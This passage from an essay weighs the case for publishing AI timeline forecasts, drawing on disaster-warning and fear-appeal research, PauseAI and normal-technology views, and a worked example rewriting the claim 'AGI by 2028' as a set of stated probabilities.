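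If careful forecasters say nothing, the public will still hear dates from people with something to sell. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) makes a similar argument about politics, that the left has ceded the debate to the right by mocking or ignoring AI. The comparison is loose, but company leaders plainly do offer timelines when others don't, often without giving probabilities. Independent forecasts don't stop them, but they give listeners something to compare those timelines with.

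Forecasters who hide what they believe also risk being found out. In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, the sociologists Mileti and Peek (2000) reviewed research on floods, earthquakes, nuclear accidents and other emergencies. They concluded that people who suspect a source of lying or telling only part of the truth may stop believing it. Views about AI are hard to keep private, because employees resign and outside reviewers compare documents, as METR did with Anthropic's two risk reports.

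Someone who has never given a date has less to fear, since they have made no public statement to contradict. The argument applies mainly to company leaders, who have to talk about their plans, and to anyone who publicly gives a later date than they believe in order to sound respectable.

### Missed dates

The best-known objection is that missed dates discredit later warnings. Ord expects some loss of credibility in 2027, because so many people have heard of *AI 2027* and much of the press reported it as a firm prediction. He writes that academics may hope listeners will interpret a year as a median, but most listeners treat it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

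A failed AI timeline may damage the credibility of people who didn't publish it. In a comment on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one reader expects effective altruists to lose some credibility for overestimating how close AGI is, though the reader thinks a 10% chance would justify their work. Ord thinks people who work on catastrophic risks could have lost much of their influence by 2035 if AI has not transformed the world by then. Keeping quiet therefore doesn't protect a cautious forecaster from this risk, because the public may hold other people's failed forecasts against the whole field.

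False alarms reduced trust in the weather experiments but usually did not destroy it. Mileti and Peek, however, found that a false alarm does little harm if officials explain why it happened, and that the explanation can leave people better informed about the hazard. AI forecasters can give part of the explanation in advance by publishing the chance that the predicted date will pass without the event.

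### Whether short timelines speed up the race

Another objection is that a forecast could help bring about the event it warns of. In the comments on Elmore's post, titotal, who found faults in the *AI 2027* model, asked why people concerned about safety wanted to convince the public that timelines were short. An investor who believed the forecast date but doubted the danger would put money into AI companies, which would lead to AI being developed sooner and with less care.

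Governments may react in the same way. Ord writes that when the White House drafted its limits on chip exports to China, it considered that the limits might push China to build its own chip industry, but it was focused on short timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to catch up and may have overtaken the United States. This suggests that believing in a near date can lead governments to favour policies whose drawbacks come later, but it doesn't show that officials got that belief from public forecasts.

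There is little evidence on whether publishing timelines affects investment. A researcher who had published work on timelines told titotal that Nvidia's share price had not visibly risen when it came out. The researcher also said that venture capitalists who took the work seriously mostly wanted to fund start-ups that build on existing models, because few of them had enough money to invest in the large laboratories. This is one person's experience, and share prices change for so many reasons that a small effect would be hard to see.

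A better reply is that if independent forecasters stopped publishing, voters who might want to slow the AI race would hear less about short timelines. Investors would still hear about them from AI companies, as they did in Anthropic's share-sale documents.

Belief in a short timeline can also lead people to call for a slowdown, as Amodei did in September. People are probably more likely to respond to a short timeline by racing if they expect the winner to stay in control of the technology. A forecaster who worries about racing therefore has good reason to explain the danger alongside the date.

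### Fear and fatalism

Frightening forecasts might make people give up. Elmore thinks timelines scare newcomers without helping them act. A commenter called tlevin replied that a specific forecast can instead shake people out of a vague sense that AI is inevitable and nothing can be done.

Psychologists have tested this with fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to persuade people to do something about it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 248 samples with 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards the recommendation. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) left out attitudes and found an average effect of 0.31 in 158 comparisons.

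Both teams also checked whether reassuring people about the recommended action helped. The table shows the average effect of fear appeals, in standard deviations, with and without each kind of reassurance.

| Reassurance | Analysis | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action works, or people are able to do it | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| The action works | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.35 | 0.18 |
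| People are able to do it | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Fear appeals without reassurance still moved people in the intended direction, but only about half as far as those with it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, which counts against the claim that frightening people without offering a solution generally makes them give up. But individual reactions vary, and Witte and Allen's earlier *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that fear appeals can also lead people to avoid or resist the warning.

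The second and third rows suggest that people mainly need to hear that the action works. Elmore advises readers to call their representatives in Congress, and a reason to think the calls make a difference may persuade more people than a reminder of how easy they are. This is tentative, because most comparisons are between different experiments, whose messages also differed in other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of reassurance separately.

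Hubinger's September warning offered neither kind, since he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The nearest equivalent is a fear appeal that casts doubt on its own recommendation. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons of this type, with an average effect of 0.23, so these messages did not generally backfire, but unlike Hubinger's warning, they did recommend something.

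This research is hard to apply to AI mainly because 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health. Someone who fears tetanus can get vaccinated, but nobody can prevent mass unemployment alone. For messages about the environment and society, the average effect was only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for a similar group of messages, perhaps partly because they also counted changes in attitude. If AI forecasts resemble these messages, they will most likely make people worry a little more but not change their behavior much.

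Forecasters also have little to gain from choosing the most frightening version of a forecast. In 21 samples that compared high and moderate levels of fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found a difference of −0.05 (confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). Extra fear had no clear benefit, but a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

### Panic

Officials often keep quiet because they expect people to panic, a belief that Mileti and Peek consider a harmful myth. They found that people panic only under rare conditions, such as being in a closed room with an obvious threat of death and too little time for everyone to escape. Most people who hear a warning look for more information, by turning on the news or calling relatives, so withholding it makes the situation worse.

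People can still overreact without panicking. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to, and 83% of them gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. People may also overreact to AI timelines when they make career decisions. Elmore reports that people who ask her organisation for advice sometimes say that a PhD is "obviously" ruled out, as if they could achieve nothing before finishing it.

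Disaster research applies better to the first hours after a warning than to years of contradictory forecasts. It also concerns physical danger, so it doesn't show how investors would react to a warning about AI companies. But it doesn't support hiding a forecast date to prevent public panic.

### The view that dates hardly matter

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI until it is safe. In an April 2025 post, she argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was "too high and too close", so most new forecasts should not change what anyone does. She thinks a plan that every update upsets was probably a bad one. She had seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 for faster but worse ones, as though work still unfinished at the median forecast date would be worthless.

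David Manheim wrote in the comments that if society faces 90% unemployment, it needs the same policies whether that happens in five years or seven.

Elmore still relies on a timeline, because "too close" is a claim about dates. If dangerous AI were 200 years away, there would be little reason to stop development now. A rough date is enough for that decision, but tlevin listed several questions that require a more precise one, such as whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI, whether students should go to graduate school, and when philanthropists should spend their money.

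Ord shows how much the first of these questions leaves open. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after, and 24% for later. A campaigner who knew only the median might work only with people likely to hold power after 2028, and would be unprepared if AI matched top experts during the current term.

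The best time to campaign for a pause might also depend on AI timelines. One commenter on Elmore's post cited the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing too early could spoil the chance of a pause later, when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore replied that campaigns gain support over time instead of using it up, and that nobody can time them so precisely.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have a different reason for paying less attention to dates. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count both as normal technologies, even though both transformed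 society. On this view, knowing the date of AGI would not help much in predicting when hospitals or courts will change.

Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They want people to ask how trials could become faster, instead of assuming either that superintelligence will remove the delay or that the delay is permanent. They call for serious institutional reform and describe resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

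The example of radiologists supports their view, since hospitals kept hiring radiologists as the software improved. But the researchers still treat the pace of AI as relevant. They plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, to get early warning of its effects. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, which implies that the timing of change matters.

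### How fast to build a safety net

Even people who agree on a policy need a date to decide how quickly to introduce it. Suppose a government wants a new system to support people who lose their jobs to AI. It can build the system in four years at the normal pace, or in two years at a higher cost and with more mistakes. The government starts in January 2027 and relies on the invented forecast that gave the milestone an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, a 32% chance by the end of 2028 and a 53% chance by the end of 2030.

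| Programme | Ready | Chance of being in time if job losses start at the milestone | Chance if they start three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, four years | Start of 2031 | 47% | 82% |
| Rushed, two years | Start of 2029 | 68% | 100% |

Rushing the programme adds 21 percentage points to its chance of being ready if job losses start at once, and 18 if they start three years later. If every date in the forecast were ten years later, the normal programme would always be ready and the government would gain nothing by rushing. Manheim could therefore be right that the policy is the same for either date, but the best speed for building it still depends on the date.

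The delay between the milestone and its effects matters as much as the date of the milestone. A three-year delay raises the normal programme's chance of being ready from 47% to 82%, which is a larger gain than rushing provides. Forecasters who want to help governments should therefore estimate when AI will affect jobs as well as when it will reach a given ability. Kapoor and colleagues also have good reason to study what holds those effects back.

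### Choices for a technologist who speaks in public

Ord argues that publishing a timeline as a single year rather than a range misleads people. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2030, and the middle 80% of his forecast ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Almost everyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five. Ord imagines a policymaker who sees the full forecast and concludes that the forecaster has no idea when AGI will come. Ord thinks that conclusion is a better summary of the forecast than "four years".

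A range without a probability is not much better than a single year, because both leave out useful information. Kokotajlo, for example, gave a 27% chance by 2028, which is high for an event of that size. Three figures preserve most of the forecast: the chance by some near date, the median, and the chance that the event takes decades or never happens. Plain words help too, because some people interpret a 50% probability as near certainty and others as fairly unlikely, as Mileti and Peek warn.

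The technologist also has to decide whether to give a personal view or a group's. Headlines can present an employee's opinion as the company's, as happened to Hubinger. A group's average may describe nobody's opinion. If half the members say 60% and the other half say 10%, the average is 35%. Mileti and Peek found that people in danger want to hear from several sources but are badly served when those sources conflict. A group can publish its average with each member's figure and the reasons the figures differ.

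Speakers should state their financial interests. Doing so may remind listeners of a motive for exaggeration, but listeners who already suspect one will probably react worse if a journalist reveals those interests later. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 US adults what they would say to the leaders of AI companies, and 32% raised corporate responsibility and trust, mostly in negative terms. The participants chose to take part and were not nationally representative, but their suspicion matches the national polls.

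Forecasters also have to decide when to update their timelines. If they choose each date as they go, critics can accuse them of waiting for favourable news. Setting the dates in advance avoids this, and forecasters can also name events that would prompt an earlier update. Mileti and Peek advise officials to repeat their last message in each update, say what has changed and explain why.

### "AGI by 2028" rewritten

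The claim "AGI by 2028" doesn't specify whether AGI will arrive before 2028 begins or before it ends. In December 2026, an employee of an AI company could replace it with the following statement, in which the probabilities are invented.

> By AGI I mean AI that does at least as well as top human experts at virtually all work that people can do on a computer. It probably won't exist by the end of 2028, but I think there is a 30% chance that it will. I put the chance at 50% by the end of 2031, and I see a 20% chance that it will come after 2045 or never. My main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. My probabilities aren't higher because much of the evidence is secret and the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. I assume that no law, agreement or chip shortage slows development. Large effects on jobs could come years later. This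 is my own view, not my employer's, and I own shares in the company. I will publish new figures on 1 June 2027, or earlier if progress speeds up or slows down sharply.

Readers of the rewritten claim can see that the speaker expects AGI not to arrive by the date in the original. Someone who thought it had an 80% chance of arriving by then could have used the same three words. Readers can now tell the two speakers apart, check the forecast against a defined event, and see which assumption failed if a new law slows development.

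The statement will almost certainly reach fewer people. It is more than 150 words long, so most of the public would see only what a journalist or social media user took from it. "AGI probably won't arrive by 2028" is also a much less exciting headline. Nobody has measured how much attention a forecaster loses by adding probabilities, though researchers could test this by showing people randomly assigned versions of a post and counting how many share each.

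A forecaster can regain some reach by also writing a short version: "I think there's a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and even odds by the end of 2031." This fits in a social media post and keeps the two most useful probabilities. But it leaves out the definition, the evidence, the conditions and the speaker's shares, so anyone who sees only the short version can't tell exactly what the speaker is predicting or why.
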